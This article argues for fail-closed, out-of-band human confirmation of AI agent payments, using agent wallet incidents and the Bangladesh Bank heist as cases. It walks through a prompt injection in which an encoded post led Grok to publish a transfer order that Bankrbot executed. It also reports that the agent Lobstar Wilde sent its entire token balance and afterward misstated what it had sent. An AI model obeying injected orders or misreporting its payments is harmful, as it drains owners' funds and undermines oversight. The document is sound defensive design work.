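# Out-of-band human confirmation that fails closed, as a safeguard for AI agents that move money

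## What the safeguard is and what it has to withstand

Out-of-band human confirmation is a safeguard for AI agents that can spend, trade or transfer money. When an agent requests a payment that carries real risk, the system holds the payment and asks a person to confirm it over a channel the agent cannot reach. The money moves only if a valid confirmation comes back. If the person refuses or doesn't answer within a set time, the request ends without a payment. This is called failing closed, as opposed to failing open, where the payment goes through if nobody answers.

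The approver is the person who must confirm a held payment. The out-of-band channel carries the request to the approver and the answer back, and neither the agent nor anyone controlling the agent can read it, write to it, or block it unnoticed. With in-band confirmation, the agent instead asks "Shall I go ahead?" in its own chat window and takes the answer there.

### Agents that pay

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that plans a task and carries it out by calling other software, some of which moves money. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, describes a shift from "click-to-pay" to "decide-to-pay" and lists early examples. Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature completes purchases on other retailers' websites for the customer. Visa and Mastercard are piloting agents that start card payments within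 preset limits. When the note appeared in April 2026, adoption was still small and people usually reviewed a purchase before it went through. Some cryptocurrency tools let an agent pay without any human involvement. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agentic commerce, describes OpenClaw, an open-source framework in which the language model can control a wallet's private keys.

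The survey sorts financial agents into four levels of autonomy. At Level 0 (advisory), the agent recommends and people do everything else. At Level 1 (supervised), it carries out pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, and people decide the exceptions. At Level 2 (delegated), it executes a broad range of transactions under a policy, and people review the results periodically. At Level 3 (fully autonomous), people set goals and constraints but do not approve individual transactions.

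With confirmation, the same agent can run at Level 2 for a €20 subscription and drop to Level 1 for a €4,800 invoice. A person can also give permission in advance with a mandate, a signed record of what the agent may buy or pay and within what limits. The safeguard is for payments that no advance permission covers well enough.

Human confirmation has to come before a payment is released, because it may be too late to stop or reverse the payment afterwards. Davidovic and Tourpe argue that high-risk or high-value payments by agents should require human approval or intervention, since errors may be difficult or impossible to reverse once a payment is legally final. Pausing the agent may not stop a payment it has already requested. *TrustBound* (2026) gives the example of a travel business whose agent requests a $200 hotel payment. No reply arrives, so the business pauses the agent. The pause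 blocks new requests, but the old one may still be in the payment provider's queue and complete minutes later, or it may already have completed with only the reply lost.

### From proposal to payment

Suppose a firm's agent has read an invoice and proposes to pay a supplier €4,800. It submits a structured instruction with the payee's account, the amount, the currency and the date. This is only a request. Davidovic and Tourpe split agentic payments into intent, authorization and settlement layers. They keep the language model in the intent layer because it can produce different outputs from the same input, and they want fixed rules to govern the other two.

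The instruction arrives at the enforcement point, the component that releases the money only with a valid approval. It first decides whether the payment needs human confirmation. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises against leaving that decision to a language model exposed to the same untrusted content as the request, since hostile text could lead the model to rate the request as low-risk. Plain rules work better, such as requiring confirmation when the amount is over a threshold or the firm has never paid the payee before. Because a large payment can be split into smaller ones that stay under the threshold, the rules also have to add payments up. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built an approval gateway whose standard policy requires a new confirmation once an agent's actions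 within ten minutes number five or total $200.

If the rules require a person's approval, the enforcement point stores the exact payment, gives it an identifier and an expiry time, and sends a request to the approver over the out-of-band channel. In the review queue that *AESP* (2026) specifies for agent payments, the request includes the proposed action, the agent's identity, the reason the policy stopped it, an urgency level and a deadline. The approver can approve, reject or modify the action, and the system verifies the signature on the answer before it signs any payment.

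The gateway described by Kodathala and colleagues shows the approver a card on a phone, composed from the stored payment rather than from the agent's account of it. The phone then signs a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the payment's details, with a key that the agent does not have. The enforcement point checks the signature, the expiry and whether anyone has already used the approval, then executes the stored payment. If the agent sends the instruction again with a different amount, the fingerprints don't match and no payment goes through.

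The whole procedure can be written as a small state machine, which lists the states a payment can be in and the events that move it between them.

| State | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Held | A valid approval of this exact payment arrives before the timeout | Released |
| Held | The approver refuses | Cancelled |
| Held | The timeout passes without a valid answer, for whatever reason | Cancelled |
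| Held | A forged answer arrives, or a used one, or one meant for another payment | Still held |
| Held | The agent changes the payee, amount or currency | Cancelled; the new version starts again at "held" |
| Held | The enforcement point loses its record of the request | Cancelled |
| Released | The payment provider reports success or failure | Closed |
| Released | The provider's reply never comes | Outcome unknown; no second payment under the same approval |

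Only the first row leads to payment. In the third row, an unanswered request can no longer be answered after the timeout. A fail-open system differs only in that row, where its next state is "released". The last row follows from the hotel example. If the reply to a payment is lost, the payment may still have gone through, and an agent that simply tries again may pay twice.

The rule behind the table is "fail-safe defaults", one of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The default is no access, and the system defines the conditions under which it grants access. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. They also observed that errors that allow improper access go unnoticed in normal use, because people seldom attempt such access in normal use. Similarly, a firm whose approvers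 always answer within five minutes could run a fail-open system for a year without finding out.

The system should also fail closed when the safeguard itself fails. In the bank example in *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying agents in organizations, losing a required payment control blocks new payments until the control is restored.

### Error, steering and a compromised machine

The safeguard has to withstand three different threats, and a design that copes with one of them may do nothing against the next.

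The mildest case is an honest agent that makes a mistake without anyone manipulating it. Mao and colleagues point out that an agent can reason correctly and still produce an incorrect transaction through an encoding error or a botched unit conversion. An agent that reads the European "4.800,00" as 480,000 pays the supplier a hundred times too much. Such an agent doesn't try to get around a check, so even an in-band question helps, up to a point. But if the error arises between the agent's plan and the payment instruction, the agent will report in good faith that it is about to pay €4,800 while the instruction is for €480,000. The approver can catch this only if the text on the screen comes from the instruction.

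A steered agent is one whose actions an attacker directs. Attackers usually do this through prompt injection, which is text written to make the agent obey it as an instruction and placed where the agent will read it. Mao and colleagues list three routes into financial agents: news and social media feeds, the names and descriptions of crypto tokens, and messages from other agents. The attacker then has the agent's access, which Kodathala and colleagues define to include the agent's memory and context, every tool it can call, every output it reads, its chat with the user, the machine it runs on and any credential stored there. An in-band confirmation is wholly within the attacker's reach. So is a confirmation link sent by email if the agent handles the user's mail, as many do. A steered agent can also choose when to make its request, tailor its explanation, and ask repeatedly.

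An attacker who has compromised the computer that hosts the agent can run their own code on it and no longer needs to persuade a model of anything. They can read saved passwords, take over a browser session already logged in to the bank, and change what appears on the screen, including a confirmation window drawn by software with no flaws of its own. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a proposed operating system for agents that exists only as a design, starts from this case and assumes an attacker who can execute any code in the agent's process.

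This last threat is the reason for using a second device. Kodathala and colleagues compared their phone-based gateway with a mode that showed the same trusted card on the agent's own machine. Results were identical in 137 of 140 combinations of attack and simulated approver, and the other three differed because of an unrelated feature. They report this as a negative result and explain that their experiments compromised the agent but never the machine's display. A firm worried only about error and prompt injection might do nearly as well with a trustworthy window on the same computer, but a firm worried about malware would not.

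Kodathala and colleagues assume that the gateway and the approver's phone can be trusted. They don't address cases where the approver knowingly confirms a harmful payment that the card describes truthfully.

### A credential that pays without asking

Everything so far assumes that all payments pass through the enforcement point. If the agent also holds a card number, an API key for the payment service or the private key of a wallet, it can pay directly. The confirmation step then covers only the payments the agent chooses to submit to it, and the agent can empty the account without the approver receiving a request.

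Mao and colleagues call for "a hard separation between cognition and custody", meaning that the part of the system that reasons should not hold the keys. In Zhao and colleagues' design, a gateway keeps the private keys, access tokens and session cookies, and the agent receives only permissions that are limited to its current task and that it cannot copy. The bank example in *AI-GRACE* includes the same condition: "the agent has no bypass credential".

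The safeguard's settings need the same protection as credentials. If an agent can raise the threshold, register a new phone as the approver's, or turn off the confirmation, the gate is agent-clearable, meaning that the agent itself can satisfy it or switch it off. For this reason, Kodathala and colleagues' gateway accepts a person's first signing key only with a one-time token sent to that person by a separate route.

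Some measured evidence supports an enforcement point outside the model. *APort Vault* (2026) tested language models on payment tasks with and without such a layer. At the benchmark's restrictive levels, the models alone made 140 unpermitted transfers in 76,842 evaluations. With the layer, they made none in 69,297 evaluations, and 25,370 of those contained a successful payment, so the layer was not refusing everything. It refused 187 transfer requests, most of them for a forbidden recipient.

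No person took part in that test. The layer applied written rules about recipients, limits and audit codes, so the result supports the enforcement point but is not evidence about human approval. A person is needed for payments that such rules can't catch because they break none of them, such as payment of a €4,800 invoice from a supplier already on the list for goods that never arrived.

### Four properties

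According to Kodathala and colleagues, an approval protects an action only if compromising the agent is not enough to produce the approval, and the approval commits to exactly the action that executes. They break this criterion down into seven technical properties. For payments, four questions cover most of what the criterion requires.

The channel has to be independent. Under NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US federal standard for logging in to systems, a secondary channel counts as separate even if both channels end on the same device, provided the device leaks nothing from one to the other without the person's participation. A compromised machine doesn't meet that condition. The standard rules out email, partly because someone may be able to open the mailbox with only a password.

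Part of the standard does not work for agents. Its typical method sends a code to the person's phone, and the person types the code into the session. If an agent is in the session, it can get the code, and because a bare code does not specify a payment, the agent can use it to approve a different payment from the one the person intended. The person's answer therefore also has to return through the second channel.

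Transaction binding ties an approval to one exact payee, amount and currency, so that it is void for any other payment. The bank example in *AI-GRACE* also includes the account, the execution date and the conditions under which the approval stays valid, and changing any detail requires a new approval. An approval becomes stale if the payment, or the circumstances it was given for, change before it is used. For example, the order may have been cancelled even though the payment details still match exactly. Making approvals expire and work only once limits this risk. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, attacks that acted after the approval succeeded every time against approvals with no such binding.

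The safeguard has to fail closed, blocking the payment if nobody responds. In one sense the criterion already requires this, since nobody has approved a payment that is released on a timeout. The default still needs separate attention because many systems leave it to whoever sets them up. AWS tells its customers to configure what happens when a reviewer does not respond. It recommends a safe fallback, "typically blocking the operation", which still allows other fallbacks.

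Last, the person must be able to judge the request. AWS warns against sending reviewers every action, which leads them to approve without checking, and against sending a proposal without the data and reasoning behind it. NIST no longer accepts a plain "approve" prompt on the phone, because attackers sent repeated prompts until some people approved one to make them stop. It now requires the person to transfer a secret between the phone and the session, which suits a login, where the person is present. An agent may be working when nobody is at the session, so payment systems need other ways to keep the approver attentive, such as limiting the number of requests and clearly displaying the payee and amount.

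This fourth property is also the least supported. Kodathala and colleagues used simulated approvers and language models instead of people, and they state that their results are not evidence of how often people catch attacks.

### What silence is worth to an attacker

A small calculation shows how much the closed default matters. Take a bad request, one that the approver ought to refuse. Let c be the chance that the attacker controls the channel and can supply the approval. If the channel is sound, let a be the chance that the approver wrongly approves and n the chance that no answer arrives before the timeout. In the remaining cases the approver refuses. The share of bad requests that gets through is then:

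- if the system fails closed: c + (1 − c)a
- if the system fails open: c + (1 − c)(a + n)

The values c = 0.05, a = 0.10 and n = 0.30 are illustrative, not estimates of any real system. With these values, failing closed lets through 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 14.5%, and failing open lets through 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.40, or 43%. The gap, (1 − c)n, consists entirely of unanswered requests.

These are averages, but an attacker can choose when a steered agent sends its request, such as at three in the morning or on a public holiday.

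| Moment of the request | a | n | Fails closed | Fails open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hour | 0.10 | 0.30 | 14.5% | 43% |
| Nobody answers | 0 | 1 | 5% | 100% |
| Approver answers everything, carelessly | 0.30 | 0 | 33.5% | 33.5% |

When nobody is available to answer, a fail-open system makes every payment, so the confirmation step gives no protection. A fail-closed system is safest at those times, because an attacker can succeed only by controlling the confirmation channel. Similarly, an attacker who can jam the channel but cannot forge an approval can steal from a fail-open system, but can only block payments in a fail-closed one.

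A closed default pushes the attacker towards the case in the third row, where the approver is present and tired. With the starting values, halving a lowers the share from 14.5% to about 9.8%, while halving c lowers it only to about 12.3%. Better judgement would therefore reduce the share more than a better channel would, though other starting values could reverse that order. Both formulas assume that the agent has no other way to pay. If it has a spare credential, the share is 100%, whatever the values of c, a and n.

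Failing closed delays some legitimate payments. With n = 0.30 and a working channel, three in ten legitimate requests lapse and somebody has to start them again. Davidovic and Tourpe say that delays from human approval can raise liquidity risk and make hedging less effective. They also don't consider a human check sufficient on its own, especially when decisions are urgent or come in clusters.

AWS suggests escalation, in which an unanswered request passes to a second reviewer before the system blocks it. If the second reviewer acts independently and behaves like the first, only 9% of good requests lapse. But escalation also gives bad requests a second chance of approval. The chance of a wrong approval rises from 0.10 to 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.13, and the share of bad requests that get through rises from 14.5% to about 17.4%. That is still far below the fail-open system's 43%, and it may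 be a reasonable tradeoff for a firm with suppliers to pay.

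## Two agent wallets that had no confirmation step

In the first half of 2026, two crypto wallets controlled by AI systems sent six-figure sums to strangers on the social network X. Neither wallet required a person to confirm payments. The published accounts are detailed enough to reason through what a confirmation step would have changed.

### Lobstar Wilde

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built the agent Lobstar Wilde on OpenClaw, a general-purpose framework for personal AI agents, and ran it for weeks without access to money. He then gave it an X account, access to trading protocols and a wallet holding $50,000, and told it to be itself and have fun, as he recounts in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash. Strangers soon created a memecoin (a cryptocurrency that trades mainly on attention) in the agent's name, directed the coin's trading fees to its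 wallet and gave it about 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the coin and sending it to people who begged for money in its replies.

On 22 February 2026, a user asked for 4 SOL, about $320 worth of the Solana blockchain's currency, to treat an uncle's tetanus infection. The agent sent about 52.4 million Lobstar tokens, its entire holding.

Reported values differ mostly because the price moved. *Криптовалютний ШІ-агент помилково подарував жебраку $442 000 замість $350 у токенах Lobstar*, from the Ukrainian technology site ITC.ua, gives about $250,000 at the moment of the transfer and $442,000 at the peak, after the story had spread. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), a machine-written entry in its incident monitor, gives $441,000. The recipient sold everything within about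 15 minutes, into a market with few buyers, and made only around $40,000.

There are two accounts of the cause. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* describes a coding error that made the agent send 52,439,000 tokens instead of the intended 52,439. This seems plausible because, if the whole transfer was worth $250,000, the smaller amount would have been worth $250, close to what the man had asked for.

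Pash gives a different explanation. The agent's session had crashed because a tool call's name exceeded a 200-character limit, and the model provider then rejected every request. He had to start a new session, which kept the agent's files but lost its conversation. OpenClaw normally prompts an agent to save important facts before it compresses a long conversation, but a crash doesn't trigger that prompt, and the agent had never written its 5% holding to a file. Pash told it to catch up by reading the old conversations. From these it learned that it had been giving tokens away, but not how many it already held. It bought about $300 worth of tokens, checked the balance only afterward, found 52 million and assumed it had just bought them all.

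Pash's version fits the facts better. The agent sent its entire balance, and a misplaced decimal point would have matched that amount only by coincidence. Pash is an interested party, but he admits fault, writing that he knew about all of these weaknesses and still made a costly oversight. He also says that there was no exploit and no prompt injection. The recipient told a sad story and asked for 4 SOL, and the agent's own error caused the larger transfer.

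### What the owner would have seen

In both accounts, the agent meant to send a few hundred dollars but issued an instruction for several hundred times as much, so it matters little for a confirmation step which account is right.

Pash and the agent already talked on Telegram, but that was an in-band channel because the agent wrote its own messages there. If the agent had asked whether it could send a beggar about $300 in tokens, Pash would probably have agreed, since it had been making such payments for days. The agent also misdescribed the payment afterward, saying in a post that ITC.ua quotes that it had tried to send four dollars, although the request was for 4 SOL.

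A useful confirmation request would have taken its figures from the payment instruction and converted them to dollars. An owner who doesn't know the day's price can't easily judge "52.4 million Lobstar", and could misread it as "52.4 thousand". It would have been hard to misread "About $250,000, the wallet's whole balance of this token", and an owner who saw that could have refused the payment without knowing anything about session resets.

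The payment would also have had to trigger a confirmation request. People wouldn't want to confirm every routine $300 gift, so a sensible rule would set a threshold above that amount. If the enforcement point had relied on the agent's own estimate of the value, this payment would have fallen below the threshold. If it had calculated the value of the instruction itself, even a cautious valuation would have exceeded the threshold, because the $40,000 that the recipient actually raised is more than a hundred times the usual gift. A fixed spending limit would also have stopped the transfer, without involving a person.

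Pash had been messaging the agent that morning and could probably have answered a confirmation request. If he had been asleep, a fail-closed system would have cancelled the payment, and the man would have received nothing, at least until the agent tried again. A fail-open system would have sent the 52.4 million tokens once the request timed out.

The engineering lessons Pash draws are to know what survives a reset and to check the balance before and after a transaction. These precautions help, but they depend on the agent or its developer remembering to take them, and this was a failure of memory. Even an instruction to ask first could have been lost in the same crash if he had given it only in conversation. The crash would not have affected an enforcement point that kept its own records.

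He may not have wanted a confirmation step. ITC.ua quotes him advising developers to give their agents no guardrails if they don't want them to seem soulless. By his account, the publicity also increased trading in the token, the fees went to the agent, and the wallet, which had started with $50,000, held over $300,000 by the end of the day. A firm that overpays a supplier can't expect to recover its money that way.

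### Grok's wallet

Bankr is a service that carries out crypto trades and transfers based on plain-language instructions, including public posts on X addressed to its account, Bankrbot. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including the account of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X.

In March 2025, a user asked Grok to name a new token. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and Bankrbot launched it. More tokens followed, and Grok's wallet received a share of the trading fees. Within a week these came to more than half a million dollars, according to The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025). An early warning came on the day of the launch, when a user talked Grok into handing over about 4 ETH of the fees, according to Peaster's *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (2025). Bankr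 responded by making its bot ignore Grok. Its founder, known as Deployer, told The Block that Grok "was not built to responsibly manage its own wallet".

On 4 May 2026, about 3 billion DRB left that wallet for a stranger's address. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. The attacker had posted an encoded message, and Grok decoded it in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order and made the transfer. The attacker's original message was deleted before CryptoSlate could examine it for *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, so this account is reconstructed from posts around the event.

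Nobody stole a password or a private key. The payment went through because Bankr's system accepted three things as sufficient, and an outsider could cause each of them.

| What the payment needed | What Bankr's system accepted | How an outsider could bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| The right to make large transfers | A Bankr Club membership token in the wallet | Send one to the wallet as a gift |
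| An order from the wallet's owner | A public reply from the linked X account | Get Grok to write the reply |
| A decision to release the money | The order itself | Nothing further to do |

The first row is the least certain. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the attacker gave Grok's wallet the membership token, which activated its full transfer capabilities. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* also describes the gift, but with the qualifier "reportedly". CryptoSlate says only that the attacker found such a token in the wallet, and treats it as one part of the explanation. There was a precedent for such a gift. In March 2025, launching a token required holding 5 million Bankr tokens. Grok's wallet didn't have them, so someone from the Bankr community sent them, and the launch went ahead. A permission that depends on what a wallet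 contains is weak if anybody can send tokens to that wallet.

The second row matters most. Bankrbot correctly identified Grok's account as the source of the order. For most X accounts, that is fair evidence that a person wants the payment. But Grok's account posts whatever a language model generates in reply to the public, so the check showed only that someone had found a prompt that made Grok post the order.

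### A wallet with no approver

Bankr said after the theft that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet, and that Bankr itself holds no keys to it. Deployer added that nobody at xAI administered the wallet. There was nobody to ask for confirmation of a transfer from Grok's wallet, whereas Lobstar Wilde had an owner who could have looked at the amount and said no.

If Bankrbot had asked for confirmation, it would most likely have asked the X account that sent the order. Grok would have answered, and the attacker could have prompted that reply much as he had prompted the first. Out-of-band confirmation would have needed a registered approver, and there was none. Without one, a fail-open system would have paid after the timeout, while a fail-closed system would have blocked this transfer and every other one until somebody appointed an approver.

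Blocking every payment would have done very little harm here, since no supplier or employee is known to have depended on payments from Grok's wallet. In March 2025, Peaster described it as an open question what X's team would do with the fees, and Deployer suggested using them to buy and destroy tokens. An ordinary business would face more disruption, because invoices would go unpaid after an approver left without a successor. But the firm would notice the vacancy quickly, before an attacker could exploit it.

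Appointing someone would not have been simple. xAI ran the chatbot, but Bankr had created the wallet automatically. Bankr ran the payment service but said that it did not control the wallet. The people who held DRB cared about what happened to the tokens, but that gave them no clear right to decide. After the theft, the question of who should decide came up anyway. About 80% of the funds went back to Bankr, and Deployer said that the DRB community would discuss the remaining 20%. A group called the DRB Task Force disputes Bankr's description of events, calling the case outright theft and saying that the attacker offered to return the 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details. If that is right, most of the money came back because the thief was careless about hiding his identity, which can't be relied on in other cases.

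According to Deployer, an earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored all replies from Grok, which would have prevented the transfer, but the developers did not carry this block over when they rewrote the agent. The old agent let any account except Grok give orders, so losing the exception let Grok give orders again without any visible failure. A rule in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense would have blocked transfers from every wallet unless a registered approver confirmed them. Losing an approver's record in a rewrite would then have stopped payments instead of allowing them. The rewrite could still have dropped the whole confirmation step, so even a closed default needs a test to check that it is still there.

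Since the theft, Bankr has restored a stronger block on Grok and pointed wallet owners to other controls, including a switch that stops the bot from acting on replies on X. Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* also describes a button that pauses all transactions, a list of permitted recipients that is off by default, and default limits of $500 per transaction and $500 per day. The DRB transfer was several hundred times the $500 limit, so either the limit did not exist in May or it did not apply to Grok's wallet. Human confirmation is not among the controls listed. Owners adjust the settings on a security page, so a wallet with no owner stays on the company's defaults.

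A second incident followed on 19 May, when Bankr announced that an attacker had got into 14 of its wallets. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that the company halted all swaps, transfers and token launches and promised to repay the losses. Bankr could therefore stop payments that went through its service, even for wallets whose keys it said it did not hold, and could presumably have delayed them until the owners confirmed. It is less clear that confirmation would have helped the 14 owners, because explanations of the breach differ. Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, attributed it to the same trust between Grok and Bankrbot. But the entrepreneur Austen Allred, one of the victims, saw no sign that anyone else had logged in to his account. That suggested stolen private keys, which would let a thief bypass any confirmation step.

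## Two thefts that got past human confirmation: Bangladesh Bank and Bybit

Unlike the two agent wallets, Bangladesh Bank and the crypto exchange Bybit had people checking payments. Thieves still moved $101 million out of Bangladesh Bank's account in February 2016 and about $1.5 billion out of a Bybit wallet in February 2025. Neither theft involved an AI agent, but the thieves were in much the same position as someone who steers a payment agent, because in each case they controlled a system that prepared payments or presented them for approval.

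### Thirty-five payment orders

Bangladesh Bank, Bangladesh's central bank, keeps dollars in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It orders payments from that account over SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. On Thursday, 4 February 2016, thieves who had broken into the bank's SWIFT system ordered 35 payments worth about $951 million. An FBI affidavit published by the U.S. Department of Justice calls the messages "real but fraudulent". They came from the bank's own computers and passed SWIFT's authentication, but nobody at the bank had authorized them.

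| Payment orders | Number | Value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| To accounts in the Philippines | 4 | $81 million | Paid; most of it lost |
| To an account in Sri Lanka | 1 | $20 million | Paid, then returned by the receiving bank |
| Remaining orders | 30 | $850 million | Never paid |

The Sri Lankan payment came back because the receiving bank, Pan Asia Banking, noticed its unusual size and a typo in the beneficiary's name, according to Insurance Journal (2016). Most of the $81 million that went to Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) in the Philippines has not been recovered. Prothom Alo's *Bangladesh Bank reserve heist*, from January 2026, lists $68,000 recovered through RCBC and about $14 million recovered by other means. Much of the $14 million probably came from Kim Wong, a casino junket operator who turned over about $15 million during a Senate investigation, according to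 the Philippine Department of Finance.

About $67 million is therefore still missing. A Dhaka court ordered the confiscation of $81 million from RCBC in September 2025 (BSS, *Dhaka Court orders confiscation of $81m from RCBC in BB reserve heist*, 2025). Prothom Alo's list of recoveries, published four months later, includes no payment under that order.

### Printouts from a compromised machine

Bangladesh Bank's SWIFT software saved each message in a database and printed a copy. Staff collected the printouts in the morning to see what had left the account overnight. According to the affidavit, the thieves' malware interfered with both the database and the printing. In a Reuters report carried by Fortune (2016), a researcher at the security company BAE Systems said the malware could delete records of outgoing orders, intercept incoming confirmations, change the balances shown in the logs and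 manipulate the printer.

The New York Fed counted on somebody reading those confirmations. In a letter quoted in The Daily Star's *NY Fed responds, defends its role*, it told Carolyn Maloney, a member of Congress, that it sends the account holder a notice immediately after every payment. "It is the responsibility of the account-holder to review such notices," it added. So for the five payments that went through, the only human check in Dhaka was an official reading a printout after the payment had been made.

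The thieves couldn't change a printed sheet once somebody was holding it, but they controlled the machine it came from, so the sheets were no more trustworthy than that machine's screen. A firm would have the same problem if it let a payment agent write the daily report that its accountant uses to check the agent's payments.

On the morning of Friday, 5 February, Zubair Bin Huda, a joint director of the bank, found the printer tray empty. He tried to print the messages manually and couldn't. "We thought it was a common problem just like any other day," he later said in a police complaint quoted by Insurance Journal. According to a Reuters investigation by Das and Spicer, the printer had failed before. Huda asked colleagues to fix it and left at about 11:15 a.m. They put off the repair and went home at about 12:30.

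His reaction was reasonable given the printer's history, which is why the check was weak. An empty tray could mean no payments, a broken printer, or a hidden theft, and no rule required staff to find out which. The bank could have had the Fed send a daily statement by another route, even on days without payments, and telephoned New York whenever one failed to arrive. That would have exposed the theft sooner, but only after the money had left the account.

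### Questions that nobody saw

Das and Spicer's investigation and the Fed's letter together give the order of events. Dhaka was eleven hours ahead of New York.

| New York time | Dhaka time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 9:55 a.m. | Thursday, 8:55 p.m. | The first order arrives, and 34 more follow over four hours. All lack the name of a correspondent bank, the next bank in the payment chain, so the Fed rejects them. |
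| Later on Thursday | Thursday night or early Friday | The thieves correct the format and resend all 35. Five clear automatically, and the Fed pays $101 million. |
| Thursday afternoon | Early Friday | The sanctions screen flags several of the other 30 orders. Fed staff find them suspicious and hold the payments. |
| End of Thursday | Friday, nearly 4 a.m. | The Fed sends its first query over SWIFT, about 12 of the orders. |
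| Thursday, about 11:30 p.m. | Friday, about 10:30 a.m. | Huda finds no printouts. |
| Friday | Friday night or early Saturday | The Fed asks about four of the payments it has already made, and about all 30 it is holding. |
| Saturday, about 1:30 a.m. | Saturday, about 12:30 p.m. | Bank staff get the messages to print and see both the orders and the queries. |
| Monday, about 1 a.m. | Monday, about noon | With SWIFT working again, the bank reports that the 35 orders are fake. |
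| Monday evening | Tuesday morning | The Fed replies that it has alerted the correspondent banks. |

The police complaint mentions queries about 46 payment orders, more than the thieves sent. That number matches the total from the Fed's three messages, which covered 12, 4 and 30 orders, but the 30 included the first 12. The Fed therefore asked about 34 of the 35 orders. The one it left out was apparently the $20 million payment to Sri Lanka.

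No answer came because it was the weekend in Bangladesh, which falls on Friday and Saturday, and the thieves had sabotaged the system that would have displayed the questions. Either would have been enough to prevent a reply. The Fed did not try to reach Bangladesh Bank any other way, and its staff had little reason to find the silence alarming. A former employee told Das and Spicer that clients often took up to three days to answer a SWIFT message, but also thought that orders for a billion dollars should have prompted the Fed to do more.

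By the time Bangladesh Bank understood what had happened, it was the weekend in New York too. Staff searched the Fed's website for contact details, sent emails and a fax, and made several phone calls, but the Fed monitored those addresses and numbers only on weekdays, and nobody there responded. In the first email, staff wrote that the bank had been hacked and asked the Fed to stop all payments.

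Much of the money could still have been recovered that weekend. Thieves withdrew $22.7 million from RCBC on Friday afternoon, according to The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared*, but about $58 million was still in the bank on Saturday, when the emails went out. Bangladesh Bank eventually sent stop requests to RCBC as well, but the withdrawals resumed on Tuesday, and only $68,305 remained when RCBC put the accounts on hold. A refusal that arrives after payment depends on every later bank in the chain acting quickly, as the Sri Lankan bank did but RCBC did not.

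Luck was a large part of why 30 orders went unpaid. The RCBC branch was on Jupiter Street in Manila, and Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran. Das and Spicer's sources say that this match caused the most alarm at the Fed. A person familiar with the Fed's handling of the case called the outcome a "total fluke". The Fed wrote in its letter that its screening protects it from paying sanctioned parties and is not designed to protect customers from unauthorized transfers. The name also appeared in the four Philippine orders that the Fed paid, so it didn't work consistently as an alarm.

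### Testing "no reply, no payment"

After the theft, press reports suggested that the Fed had asked Bangladesh Bank to reconfirm the payments and then paid without waiting for an answer. That would have been a clear case of failing open, and a rule of "no reply, no payment" would have saved the money.

The Fed denies it, and the order of events supports the denial. The Fed had no general policy of reconfirming orders from central banks, and it paid the five orders before asking about any of them. When it asked about unpaid orders, it received no reply and did not pay them. As a result, $850 million stayed in the account, about 89% of what the thieves had ordered. The other $101 million left because nothing in the Fed's system required it to ask before paying.

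Besides a rule about silence, the Fed would have needed a rule about when to ask for confirmation, and the bank's payment history suggests a good one. In the eight months to January 2016, Bangladesh Bank sent the Fed 285 payment instructions, fewer than two per working day, and a source close to the bank told Das and Spicer that none was for a payment to an individual. If the Fed had required confirmation for every payment to an individual, it would have had no reason to query the bank in those eight months, and it would have held all four Philippine payments.

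That rule would have missed the $20 million to Sri Lanka, which was addressed to a non-governmental organization. A limit on the number of orders per day could have caught it, if the limit also counted rejected orders. The thieves sent 35 badly formatted orders before the Fed accepted any, so a limit that counted only successful payments would have started from zero when the corrected orders came in.

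Even with the right trigger, the Fed would have sent its question over SWIFT, where the thieves had an operator's credentials and could send authenticated messages in the bank's name. They had corrected and resent 35 rejected orders the same day, so they could react to the Fed during the theft. If the Fed had held the first five orders and asked what they were for, the thieves might have made up an answer. No published account describes them replying to the queries the Fed did send, but they had less reason to reply by then, because $101 million was already on its way. The chance that the attacker controls the channel, c in the formula from the first section, would have been close to 1, and failing closed does little against an attacker who can supply the reply.

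Confirmation therefore failed at Bangladesh Bank because the channel was not independent. The orders, the notices of payment and the Fed's questions all passed through the same compromised system. Blocking unconfirmed payments by default would have helped reliably only if the Fed had asked for confirmation before paying and had used some route other than SWIFT.

### The telephone call that came afterward

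The two banks soon adopted something close to that. According to an internal Bangladesh Bank document described by Financial Advisor, the New York Fed insisted on a new security protocol, which took effect on 15 February 2016. Fortune's *NY Fed and Bangladesh’s Central Bank Are Scaling Back Cybersecurity Measures* (2016), another Reuters report, says that under this protocol the Fed could act on a SWIFT order from Dhaka only after calling one of two or three named officials and checking the official's voice against a sample.

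This was out-of-band human confirmation that failed closed, and it would probably have stopped the theft on 4 February. The Fed would have called Dhaka at about nine in the evening or later. An official who answered would presumably have said that the bank hadn't ordered the payments, and if nobody had answered, the money would have stayed in New York.

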